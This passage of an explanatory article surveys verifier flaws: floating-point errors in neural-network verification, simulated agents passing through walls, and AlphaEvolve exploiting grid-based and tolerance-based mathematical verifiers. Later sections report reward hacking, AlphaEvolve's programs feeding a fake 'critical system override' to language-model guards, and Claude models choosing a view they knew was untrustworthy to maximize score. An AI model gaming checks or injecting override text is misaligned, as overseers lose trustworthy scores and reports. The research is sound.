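A tighter method bounds each ReLU with a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 because the x terms cancel, so h is at least 0.5 in the whole box, without any splitting. In larger networks, these linear bounds are usually not exact, and programs split the boxes or neurons that remain inconclusive, a combination called *branch and bound*.

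### How far the verifiers reach

The best programs now handle the ACAS Xu rules easily. In 2017, proving the first rule took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and one of the single-network rules took 50 hours. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination of rule and network, three programs settled all 186, including the one on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved 139 and refuted 47.

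The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. A year later there were 13 programs and 30 sets. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or about 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

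Networks that classify pictures are harder to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the tasks in one set, which used networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. It settled 63% in another set, which the designer had deliberately filled with difficult cases.

The boxes for pictures are also much smaller. An ACAS Xu rule covers a wide range of encounters, while a typical picture rule covers one photograph and tiny changes to its pixels, often by one to eight steps on a scale of 255. Proofs for 100 photographs check a small box around each one but leave out nearly all other pictures, including a new photograph of the same object.

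Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed program, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They recorded one such answer from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck.

### Searching for a failure

Finding one bad input is often much easier than proving that none exists. An *adversarial search* starts at a point in the box and repeatedly changes the inputs in the direction that lowers h, while staying in the box. For h = 4|x| − 1, a search starting at the grid point x = 0.5 moves to x = 0 and finds the violation that the grid missed.

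Such searches are effective at finding violations. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program in the 2026 competition, runs one first and then tries to prove the rule without any splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. The slope may lead the search away from a narrow violation, or h may be flat at the starting point because the relevant neurons are off. One set of competition tasks contains counterexamples that its designers hid from this kind of search.

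SobolBox, another entrant, treats a failed search as evidence of safety. It spreads test points evenly through the box, searches around the most promising ones and can report that a rule holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers. On 21 tasks involving networks that generate pictures, it found 10 of the 12 known violations and got the other two wrong.

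### Errors from rounding

A proof can cover every point in a box and still fail for the program that runs the network. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation. For example, the common 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0 instead of 1. Subtracting first gives 1, so the result depends on the order of operations.

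Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for pictures on which floating-point error matters. They darkened a picture until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added random adjustments of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels. If the answer changed, the proof was false for the program that actually ran.

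They tried 64 pictures on each of five versions of the software and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One version, which uses a faster but less accurate way of multiplying, accounted for 32 of the successes. The pictures were chosen because they were extremely close to the limit. An ordinary picture usually has far more clearance than the rounding error, but someone who wants to fool the system can choose a picture that doesn't.

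Jia and Rinard warn that proving the rule for slightly larger changes than necessary is not a guaranteed remedy unless the extra margin is based on a bound on the rounding error. Someone who supplies the network can also choose weights that enlarge the error. Jia and Rinard built such a network and fooled a second verifier, which the darkened pictures had not fooled because its bounds were looser.

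The competition doesn't settle such cases either. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against another program's proof. Two programs can therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both get credit.

Sound floating-point verification treats rounding as another source of uncertainty. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and allows for the error in each operation of the network. In the example above, it would place the first sum between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the final result between 0 and 2. It therefore couldn't certify that the result is at least 0.5, and it shouldn't, because the program may return 0. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers this kind of soundness on ordinary processors.

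The guarantee applies only to software and hardware that match the verifier's assumptions about rounding. If an engineer moves the network to a lower-precision chip or switches to a faster multiplication method, the guarantee may no longer hold.

Jia and Rinard also suggest removing the rounding error. If the numbers entering a layer are multiples of a and the weights are multiples of b, every exact total is a multiple of ab. If ab is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed total to the nearest multiple of ab recovers the exact one. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic then also applies to the running program, but researchers know less about training such networks to resist small changes in their inputs.

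## Do agents trained in simulators learn to use missed collisions?

Many robots run on neural networks trained in a physics engine by *reinforcement learning*. The training program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. If the engine fails to stop a simulated robot at a wall and there is more reward on the other side, the network can learn to send the robot through the wall.

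The clearest account of an agent learning to use missed collisions is a bug report about AntMaze, a standard test in which a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learns to find its way through a maze. In *[Bug Report] Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, the GitHub user abagaria reported that the ant could go through the walls, which it did rarely at first but more reliably as training continued.

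According to Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, the ant by default gets a reward of 1 for coming within half a metre of the goal and 0 everywhere else. abagaria's algorithm also rewarded the ant for being in places it had rarely visited. The maze is U-shaped, with the start and the goal at the two tips. On abagaria's map of the ant's positions, one path goes through the wall near the start and comes out near the goal.

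### How an accident becomes a habit

The bug report doesn't trace how the behaviour developed, but the ordinary workings of reinforcement learning could produce it:

1. While trying out slightly random movements, the ant happens to get through the wall.
2. It has rarely been in that part of the maze, so it receives a large novelty reward.
3. The learning algorithm, TD3, stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so one crossing can influence many adjustments to the network.
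4. Similar movements become more likely. The ant spends more time at that stretch of wall and tries more variations, and training favours the ones that work best.

Small gains compound over rounds of training. If each round multiplies the odds of a crossing by 1.5, its probability rises from one in a thousand to about one in two after 17 rounds.

Novelty rewards fade as a place becomes familiar. Under a common formula, the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Novelty alone could therefore lead agents to use the crossing often for a while and then gradually stop. But this crossing ended near the goal, and the reward for reaching the goal doesn't fade.

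The ant didn't need to understand that the simulator can miss collisions. Its inputs cover its own position, posture and speed, the position of the goal and, optionally, the forces on its body, but no picture or map of the walls. The network may have learned where the ant tends to get stuck, but nothing suggests that it represented the collision test as unreliable. This looks like reinforced exploitation, where training rewards the use of a flaw that the agent doesn't need to understand.

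### Did the ant jump the wall between time steps?

The ant probably didn't get past the wall through a missed collision. The simulation's time step is 0.01 seconds, and the blocks that form the maze's walls are 4 m wide, so the ant would have to move at more than 400 m/s to clear a block within one step. An unstable simulation can produce such speeds for an instant, but the ant more likely sank into the wall and moved through it over many steps. It may also have climbed over the wall, which abagaria's map can't rule out because it shows only horizontal positions.

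AntMaze runs in MuJoCo, whose soft contacts let objects sink into each other. The engine removes an overlap over several steps, so a strong enough push can keep two objects overlapping. In *body with mesh geom fits through hole slightly smaller than it*, a MuJoCo user describes a ball that falls through a funnel even though it is 1% too wide for the opening.

The fix depends on the cause. A shorter time step prevents objects from jumping through each other between steps, while a deep overlap may call for stiffer contacts or weaker motors.

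### Which faults do agents exploit?

Most other reports of agents beating a physics engine also involve something other than a collision missed between steps.

| Behaviour | What earned reward | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Soft robots vibrate across the floor | Moving along the ground | Gap between time steps |
| Evolved swimmers twitch | Swimming speed | Energy gained by the integrator |
| Evolved jumpers knock their own corners together | Height | Faulty collision detection and response |
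| Hiders push ramps through a wall | Staying out of sight | Probably deep overlap |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | Seeing the hiders | Rules for the agents' actions |
| Sonic slips through walls | Moving right | Unknown |
| Obstacle Tower agent passes locked doors | Passing doors and finishing floors | Unknown |
| Humanoid flies | Novelty | Joint limits, excessive force or a long time step |

The soft robots are the clearest case of a gap between time steps. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Cheney and colleagues bred them by *evolutionary search*, in which a program keeps the best designs in each generation and makes altered copies of them. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the floor between steps. At the next step the simulator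 detected the overlap and pushed them out, which added energy that moved them along.

Here the search could change the sampling interval itself by changing the robot's body. If the engine pushes back like a spring, the energy it adds grows with the square of the penetration depth, so a step twice as long can add four times the energy.

Karl Sims bred virtual creatures from blocks in the early 1990s and published the work in 1994. At first, the simulator used a simple integration method that kept each velocity constant for a whole step. With this method, a part that swings back and forth overshoots slightly at each step and gains energy. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the gain is about 0.4% per step for a part that swings once a second, and about 10% for one that swings five times a second. As a result, the search produced creatures that moved quickly through the water by twitching small body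 parts. Other creatures touched two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a collision bug and threw them into the air.

Sims's published system used an integrator that adjusted its step size based on its estimated error, and it shortened a step if objects overlapped too deeply. After the repairs, the search found many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a rebuilt version of the system, from 1999 and 2000, that had the same problem. It ran on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine and time steps of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too fast for the engine, and their parts flew off in all directions. A typical run evaluated up to 300 creatures in each of 50 to 100 generations, so even a rare weakness had many chances to appear. Taylor and Massey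 expected evolutionary searches to run into such weaknesses in any engine.

### Hide-and-seek, Sonic and the locked doors

The most famous examples come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which agents played hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo simulator. At each time step, every hider gained 1 point if all hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

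After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters. Another 75 million games later, the seekers used ramps to get in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps away. After 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter. Training on this scale turns up very unlikely accidents, since one with a one-in-a-million chance per game would happen about 380 times.

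But box surfing doesn't involve a missed collision. An agent could apply a force to itself even when its feet were off the ground, so it could stand on a box, hold it, and drag itself and the box along.

The hiders' trick with the ramps did involve contact. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. A ramp under a steady push doesn't move fast, so deep overlap is a better explanation than a jump between steps. The penalty for leaving the play area applied to agents, so the hiders could push a ramp outside without a penalty. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, adds that seekers could launch themselves upward by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

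In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog learned to slip through walls, which let it keep moving right and score more. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* places this in the game's water zones. Sonic moves more slowly under water, so speed isn't an obvious explanation for how the agent got through the walls. The trick didn't decide the contest, which used new levels. OpenAI reported that the winning entries were general learning methods, and the best score was 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000.

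In the game Obstacle Tower, an agent climbs through floors of rooms and puzzles. One developer's agent learned to pass through locked doors without fetching the key. The game's maintainers asked whether this also happened at normal speed or only when the simulation ran fast. An answer might have shown whether timing was involved, but the public discussion doesn't include one.

The rewards draw agents to doors. According to Two Six Technologies' *Retrospective on the Unity Obstacle Tower Challenge*, an agent earns 0.1 for passing through a door and 1 for completing a floor. Keys are hard to learn about. The agent in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) headed for doors whether it needed them or not, picked up keys mostly by chance and sometimes ignored one in plain view. It is easier for such an agent to learn to go through a door that fails to stop it than to learn to search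 for a key.

In *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, tingxfan rewarded a simulated humanoid for novelty, and it learned to fly. Another user got the same result when trying to teach a four-legged robot to jump. The engine's developer listed several possible causes, including joint limits, excessive forces and too long a time step, and recommended reducing the forces and the time step. Changing both at once may fix the problem, but it can't show which one was responsible.

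### Recent cases

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports failure rates, though not for collisions missed between steps. It examines neural networks that learn from recordings to predict how a walking robot will move. Controllers trained inside some of these networks fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics engine.

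The networks learned from 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall. Training also took the failed controllers 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than it took a successful one. They exploited situations missing from the data, where the simulator's predictions were wrong in their favour.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found false collisions rather than missed ones. They tested robot-control models in simulated tasks such as placing a can in a basket. The physics engine PhysX sometimes reported that the can was about 2 cm inside the basket's wall when the two weren't touching. It then removed this false overlap in a single step, which threw the can out at several metres per second. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures contained such an error.

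The models weren't exploiting the fault, which usually made them fail when they would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. An agent that benefits from strange physics hasn't necessarily learned to exploit it, because the same fault may be common in behaviour that nobody trained to use it.

### Players who exploit the gap on purpose

Players of Super Mario 64, a 1996 Nintendo game, knowingly exploit missed collisions, which a trained agent may do by habit. The game moves Mario, the player's character, in four equal steps per frame and checks for walls and floors after each step. A wall stops Mario if a check finds him within about 50 units of its surface on either side. To pass through it undetected, he has to move more than 100 units in one step, or more than 400 units per frame. His ordinary running speed is about 32 units per frame.

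Players reach these speeds through another bug: the game limits Mario's forward speed in a long jump but not his backward speed, so repeated backward jumps on a staircase make him extremely fast. Skilled players calculate in advance where the four tests will fall. Some also write programs that try huge numbers of button sequences. Such a program doesn't need to represent the gap between tests, although the player who chose its target knows the gap is there.

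Players could adapt at once to a change in the collision tests. If the game ran eight tests per frame instead of four, they would know that they needed twice the speed. In a 1997 re-release, Nintendo removed the backward speed bug, which was the main way to gain that speed, but didn't change the spaces between the tests.

### What would a controlled test show?

Nearly all the collision cases are anecdotes that people noticed because they looked odd. A robot finger 2 mm inside a cup is much harder to notice than an ant inside a wall. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on training robot hands, found that researchers measure such overlaps in the reference motions that robots learn from, but never in the trained robots' own motions. The anecdotes therefore can't show how often agents exploit missed collisions.

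Even a visible overlap may be harmless. *DeVI* (2026) explains that engines often use simpler shapes for collisions than for display, so two objects can appear to overlap when their collision shapes don't. It adds that the collision shapes themselves can also overlap, because the engine stops improving its solution for the contacts after a fixed number of iterations.

A test also needs a baseline for how often a robot passes through obstacles without any learning. In *Robot sometimes(!) driving through obstacles*, a user of NVIDIA's simulation software found that a mobile robot collided properly about 80% of the time and otherwise drove through obstacles, with no recognizable pattern. If an agent trained in that simulation drove through obstacles in 20% of its attempts, that alone would not be evidence that it had learned to use missed collisions.

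A controlled experiment could train the same agent many times and change one thing at a time:

- **The time step.** An agent 10 cm across has to move more than 20 cm between tests to jump a wall 10 cm thick. With a top speed of 30 m/s, it can do so if the steps last 0.01 seconds but not if they last 0.005 seconds. If it still gets through at the shorter step, the cause is something else.
- **The wall's thickness.** At the longer step, a wall more than 20 cm thick should also stop every jump. Crossings by slow pushing might continue.
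- **The reward for crossing.** If crossing pays nothing, its frequency should stay near the accidental rate. If the frequency rises only when crossing pays, reinforcement is the likely cause.

After training, the experimenter could change the time step again and see whether the agent adjusts its speed at once, as a player would. An immediate adjustment would be evidence that the agent knowingly exploits missed collisions, provided that it could detect the change and hadn't trained with several different time steps.

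Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for missed collisions. Zhou and colleagues come closest, with an experiment on false collisions. They record every command to the robot's motors, rebuild the scene from its starting conditions and replay the commands, which reproduces the episode exactly. They then repeat the replay with one engine setting changed, in some cases only from a tenth of a second before the error. Everything before the change is identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the new setting.

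Replays helped the researchers trace the error to a numerical threshold in PhysX. With the smaller threshold from a later version, the number of scripted can-and-basket episodes containing an error fell from 18 to 1. But replays can't show whether reward made a behaviour more frequent. That requires training agents again under different rewards.

### Do the fixes last?

Fixing one exploit in a simulator does not remove the pressure to find others. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at the floor, raised the minimum size of their robots and changed the formula for the time step. In hide-and-seek, the hiders at first won by carrying a wall away across an endless plain. The developers enclosed the play area and penalized agents that went too far outside it, but the agents later discovered box surfing and the tricks with ramps. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that agents quite often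 find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Some developers therefore use learning agents to look for faults before they release a task. *dm_control* (2020), which presents a set of simulated control tasks, describes running several kinds of agent on every task and revising the design until the physics was stable and the agents could no longer exploit it. This testing finds only the exploits those agents could discover in their training time.

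Another approach is to prevent agents from benefiting from an exploit. *ConCent* (2026) ends a training episode when objects overlap severely. Taylor and Massey counted the physics engine's warnings and stopped evaluating any creature that caused too many. Such a rule needs to run at every physics step. AntMaze repeats each of the ant's actions for five physics steps, so checking for overlap only once per action could miss an overlap that began and ended between checks.

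AntMaze could end an episode without a reward whenever the straight line between two successive positions of the ant's body passes through a wall. This test would catch both jumps and slow pushes, but the line could also clip a corner that the ant had walked around. The Farama Foundation's version history for the maze lists corrections to the reward and the starting positions, but none to the wall collisions.

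*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends replaying some successful runs with a smaller time step, greater numerical precision or slightly different contact settings as a final check, and discarding behaviours that no longer succeed. This takes little compute and would expose many behaviours that depend on a particular step length. But it can also reject a delicate movement that would work on a real robot, and it can miss an exploit that doesn't depend on the changed settings, such as box surfing.

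## Do AI systems exploit the grids inside numerical verifiers, and do they know it?

Mathematicians now use AI systems to search for shapes, functions and arrangements that beat the best known ones. A program called a verifier scores each candidate, often by checking it at finitely many points. A candidate that breaks the rules between those points can get a score that no valid candidate could reach.

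This has happened with AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 problems. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a verifier and a simple first program.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. Each new program usually gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for a good candidate. Its score is that of the best candidate it finds.
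4. The higher-scoring programs go on to the next round.

A single program may try millions of candidates between two calls to the language model. If one of them exploits the verifier, the score doesn't show whether the language model planned the exploit or the program found it by trial and error.

Most of the results were legitimate. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36 others.

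### Impossible scores

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the verifiers. This happened partly because some verifiers checked a rule about a whole range, such as "this function is never negative", only at separate points.

The clearest example in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* is about networks of dots and lines. A network's edge density is the share of pairs of dots joined by a line. Its triangle density is the share of triples of dots in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density, and mathematicians already know the answer.

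AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The verifier plotted each network's two densities as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better, and AlphaEvolve soon produced an area smaller than the true minimum.

All 100 of AlphaEvolve's points were valid, but the lines between them weren't. A large network with an edge density of 1/2 can have no triangles, and one with an edge density of 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The true curve bulges above the line between such points, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, just as a robot's path cuts a corner between two waypoints.

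The team fixed this with a Lipschitz bound. When the edge density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. The new verifier therefore draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measures the area under all of these lines. This never underestimates the curve, and with points 0.01 apart, it overestimates the height by at most 0.03. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer.

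In another problem, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates to get an impossibly high score. For example, the verifier would greatly underestimate the area under a function that is almost zero at the sampled points and tall between them. The score formula divided by the square of the area, so an underestimate could raise the score enormously.

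Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The other integrals in this problem compare the function with a shifted copy of itself. For a step function, they change linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so the lowest value is always at one of those shifts, and testing that finite set covers every shift.

Exact arithmetic can help too. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team wrote a fast verifier they call "leaky", which used rounded numbers, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Each function was a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve. The bell curve is always positive, so the function changes sign only where the polynomial does, and algebra can count those changes exactly without a grid. Exact fractions alone don't close the gaps in a grid.

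### Exploiting a tolerance

A verifier that checks whether two distances are equal usually accepts a tiny difference, to allow for rounding. One problem is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. An early verifier for this problem accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the distances to them indistinguishable.

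The score in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which penalizes placing corners very close together. If the shortest side and the error are both 10⁻¹⁰, the score is 10¹⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three other corners at the same distance from it, but found none in which every corner has four.

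A tolerance is harmless if a proof accounts for the error it allows. AlphaEvolve found 593 equal spheres in 11-dimensional space that all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. The verifier allowed a total overlap of less than 10⁻²⁰, and the team then proved that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

### Preventing the sofa from clipping the corner

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a hallway of width 1. In 1992, Joseph Gerver found one with an area of about 2.2195. Baek's *Optimality of Gerver's Sofa* (2024) proves that no larger one exists, so any verifier that reports a larger area must be wrong.

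AlphaEvolve proposes a path as a list of positions and rotations. The verifier starts with a shape that fills the hallway and cuts away every part that leaves the hallway along the path. If it made these cuts only at the listed positions, the sofa could clip through the corner between two of them. If the list had only one position before the corner and one after it, a straight sofa of any length would fit at both, so the score would have no upper limit.

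Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by counting only the parts of the sofa they could show stayed inside the hallway throughout the motion. The sofa is therefore not an observed case of cheating, unlike the networks and the irregular functions. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of Gerver's area. It also found a three-dimensional sofa for a corridor with two turns, with a volume of at least 1.81 as computed by the verifier, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier design.

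Checking a motion at every instant is hard even when the sofa's shape is known. *Certified Geometry and Admissible Motion of Gerver's Sofa* (2026) points out that a plot of the moving shape doesn't prove that the constraints hold at every angle in a continuous range. The smallest visible clearance is about a thousandth of the hallway's width, and the paper uses exact fractions to certify it.

### Is the sofa verifier watertight?

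*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) examines the verifier for the three-dimensional sofa. The verifier represents the sofa as a grid of points and adds positions to the path until neighbouring ones differ by at most 0.005 units and 0.05 degrees. It then splits each step into a move along each of the three axes and a rotation.

Tang proves that this covers every instant of each point's motion. Any line parallel to an axis crosses the corridor in a single unbroken stretch, so a point that moves along such a line and is inside the corridor at both ends stays inside throughout. For a rotation, the program encloses the point's arc in a box and tests the box's eight corners. In this corridor, if all the corners are inside, the whole box is inside, and so is the arc.

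But the sofa is solid, and the verifier tracks only points. It counts a small cube as part of the sofa if the 64 grid points in and around the cube all stay inside the corridor. Near the corridor's inner edges, part of a rotated cube could stick out between those points, by a distance comparable to the grid spacing. Tang notes that the original code relies on an unproven assumption that this doesn't matter. The verifier now accounts for motion between time samples, but not yet for the parts of the sofa between grid points. Comparisons between sofas are still fair, because the same assumption applies to all of them.

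The precautions also reduce the volume. AlphaEvolve's path gets a volume of 1.818 with the fine steps, but only 1.770 with steps of up to 0.05 units and one degree, because each point then has to clear longer detours.

### The same exploits without a language model

Tang improved the record to 1.856, using a finer grid and a better path. (On the original grid, the new path gets 1.836.) The search used ordinary numerical optimizers, with no language model, and a quicker score that tested sampled positions. Three weaknesses came to light:

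- **Too few positions.** The score filled in positions between the listed ones according to a scheme fixed at the start. The optimizer moved the listed positions about 30% further apart, so the score tested the motion too thinly. It reported a volume of 1.890, but a fresh calculation gave 1.841.
- **A penalty that barely registered the stretching.** Tang considered a simple penalty on the spacing. In one example, stretching the path by 10% meant that it needed 47% more test positions, but the penalty measured an increase of only 4%.
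- **A coarse grid.** One run improved the volume by 0.0040 on its own grid. On a grid twice as fine, only 0.0005 of that remained.

Tang then rebuilt the test positions every 25 rounds or 45 minutes, used a better penalty, optimized on a finer grid and checked the gain on an even finer one. This time 65% of the gain survived the check. The improved path scored lower than the starting path on the coarsest grid, so a check on that grid would have rejected it.

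These optimizers represent the numbers in the path and the score, but not the idea that a score can be wrong, so their exploitation was incidental. The same explanation could apply to AlphaEvolve's networks, especially as the team hadn't told AlphaEvolve what the problem was and had asked only for 100 lists of numbers.

A failure outside the test points isn't necessarily exploitation. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that, for every n, covers an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. They scored the program only when n was a perfect square, which is true of only 45 of the numbers from 1 to 2,025. The resulting program found the best tiling for all perfect squares but was unreliable for other sizes. Its score didn't depend on its results at those other sizes, so it gained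 nothing by failing there.

### What did AlphaEvolve's language model write?

The language model's written reasoning is better evidence of what it represented. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* quotes some of this reasoning from a problem about stacking blocks to lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The model mentioned by name the rounding tolerance in the verifier's code, then pulled the stack back by twice that amount to make sure it passed. It clearly represented the tolerance, but used it to stay within the rules.

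The reasoning in another experiment does describe an attack, though not on a grid. Three guards, played by cheap language models, stand in front of doors that hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and some of the guards lie. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks two yes-or-no questions and then picks a door.

AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won $110 every time, but they earned only $83 on average because the guards got confused. Its language model identified the guards as the problem and tried simpler wording. When that didn't help enough, it proposed that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later programs told the guards that a system error had occurred and that they must now tell the truth, which raised the average to $103. A fake "critical system override" then raised it to $110.

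This is good evidence of knowing exploitation, because the text named the weak component and proposed a way to exploit it, and the programs then did so. For the network and integral exploits, Georgiev and colleagues describe the candidates and their scores but quote no such reasoning.

### An agent that chooses the grid

In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) let an agent choose how finely the verifier sampled its data. The task was to identify the equation behind a simulation, such as one of a pollutant that drifts and spreads along a river. The verifier had a library of eight possible terms and tried all 92 combinations of up to three. It could identify a combination, report that the true equation needed a term outside the library, or return no verdict.

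The agent could only choose one of twelve *views* of the data, each with 7, 13 or 25 time samples and two to five *test functions*. It couldn't change the data, the library or the verifier.

Test functions help the verifier deal with noise. Estimating a rate of change directly from noisy data is unreliable, so the verifier multiplies both sides of a proposed equation by a smooth wave φ and integrates over time. If φ is zero at the start and end, then

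∫ u′φ dt = −∫ uφ′ dt

and the rate of change u′ is no longer needed. If the equation is right, both sides give the same number.

The simplest example is u = t between 0 and 1, which obeys the equation u′ = 1. The two sides are then −∫ tφ′ dt and ∫ φ dt. Using Simpson's rule, the same method of estimating integrals as the verifier, gives these results:

| Test function φ | Time samples | Left side | Right side | True value of both |
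|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(πt) | 7 | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| sin(5πt) | 7 | −0.852 | 0.252 | 0.127 |
| sin(5πt) | 25 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The wave sin(5πt) has five humps and dips, and seven samples are too few to capture them. The two sides of a correct equation then don't match, and the verifier reports that a term is missing.

In one simulated case, the view with seven samples and five test functions gave a misfit of 95%, and the verifier wrongly rejected the library. With 25 samples and two test functions, the misfit was 0.6%, and the verifier identified the right terms.

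### A score that rewards the wrong view

The agent earned 10 points for any definite verdict, plus a bonus. For an identification, the bonus was at most 1 point. For a rejection, it was the misfit divided by 0.2, minus 1, capped at 4 points. Any rejection with a misfit above 40% therefore scored higher than every possible identification. In the case above, the wrong rejection earned 13.77 points and the correct identification 10.87.

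Oikonomou and Raonic compared three rules for choosing the view in 1,800 cases. In 300 of these, the true equation needed a term outside the library.

| Rule for choosing the view | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Always 25 samples and five test functions | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| Agreement among four views | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |

The highest-scoring view always rejected the library, so it was right only in the 300 cases where a term was missing. Much of this failure was due to the particular score used. In a separate set of 180 cases with no missing term, choosing the highest score was wrong in all 180, but adjusting two constants in the score reduced the errors to as few as 13.

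The agreement rule accepts a verdict only if the views with two, three, four and five test functions all give it at the same number of time samples. The rule accepted a verdict in 79.89% of cases. In the three cases it got wrong, all four views with seven samples made the same error, and so did a reference calculation with 49 samples.

The harmful view can also differ between experiments. Oikonomou and Raonic repeated the experiment on 900 cases from PDEBench, a public collection of simulations. Choosing the highest score gave 72 wrong verdicts. In 69 of them, the verifier accepted an equation that lacked its diffusion term, always using the view with 25 samples and two test functions, which had given the right answer in the earlier example. The view with 25 samples and five test functions was right in all 900 cases. The agreement rule made no errors but gave no verdict in 255 cases.

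Agreement between views can't correct a verifier that is unreliable in all of them. In a separate two-dimensional test, even the high-resolution reference was right only 57% of the time. In the 11,000 cases with no missing term, the agreement rule gave 6,761 verdicts, and all of them were wrong.

### How three Claude models chose

Oikonomou and Raonic also had three of Anthropic's Claude models choose a view. Each model got a table of the twelve views, with the number of samples, the verdict, the misfit and the score for each, and had to pick one in a single reply. The instructions varied. These are the wrong verdicts in 180 cases with no missing term:

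| Instruction | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximize the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

When the researchers shuffled the table's rows for 72 of the cases under the score instruction, the models still chose the view with seven samples and five test functions in 195 of 216 replies, so they weren't just picking a fixed row.

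In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models which view was least trustworthy. This time there were 216 cases, including 36 in which a term really was missing. Opus named the harmful view in 188 cases, Sonnet in 158 and Haiku in 163. In those same cases, the models had chosen it 2, 9 and 19 times, respectively, when told to be accurate, and 175, 154 and 156 times when told to report missing physics.

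### Did the models know?

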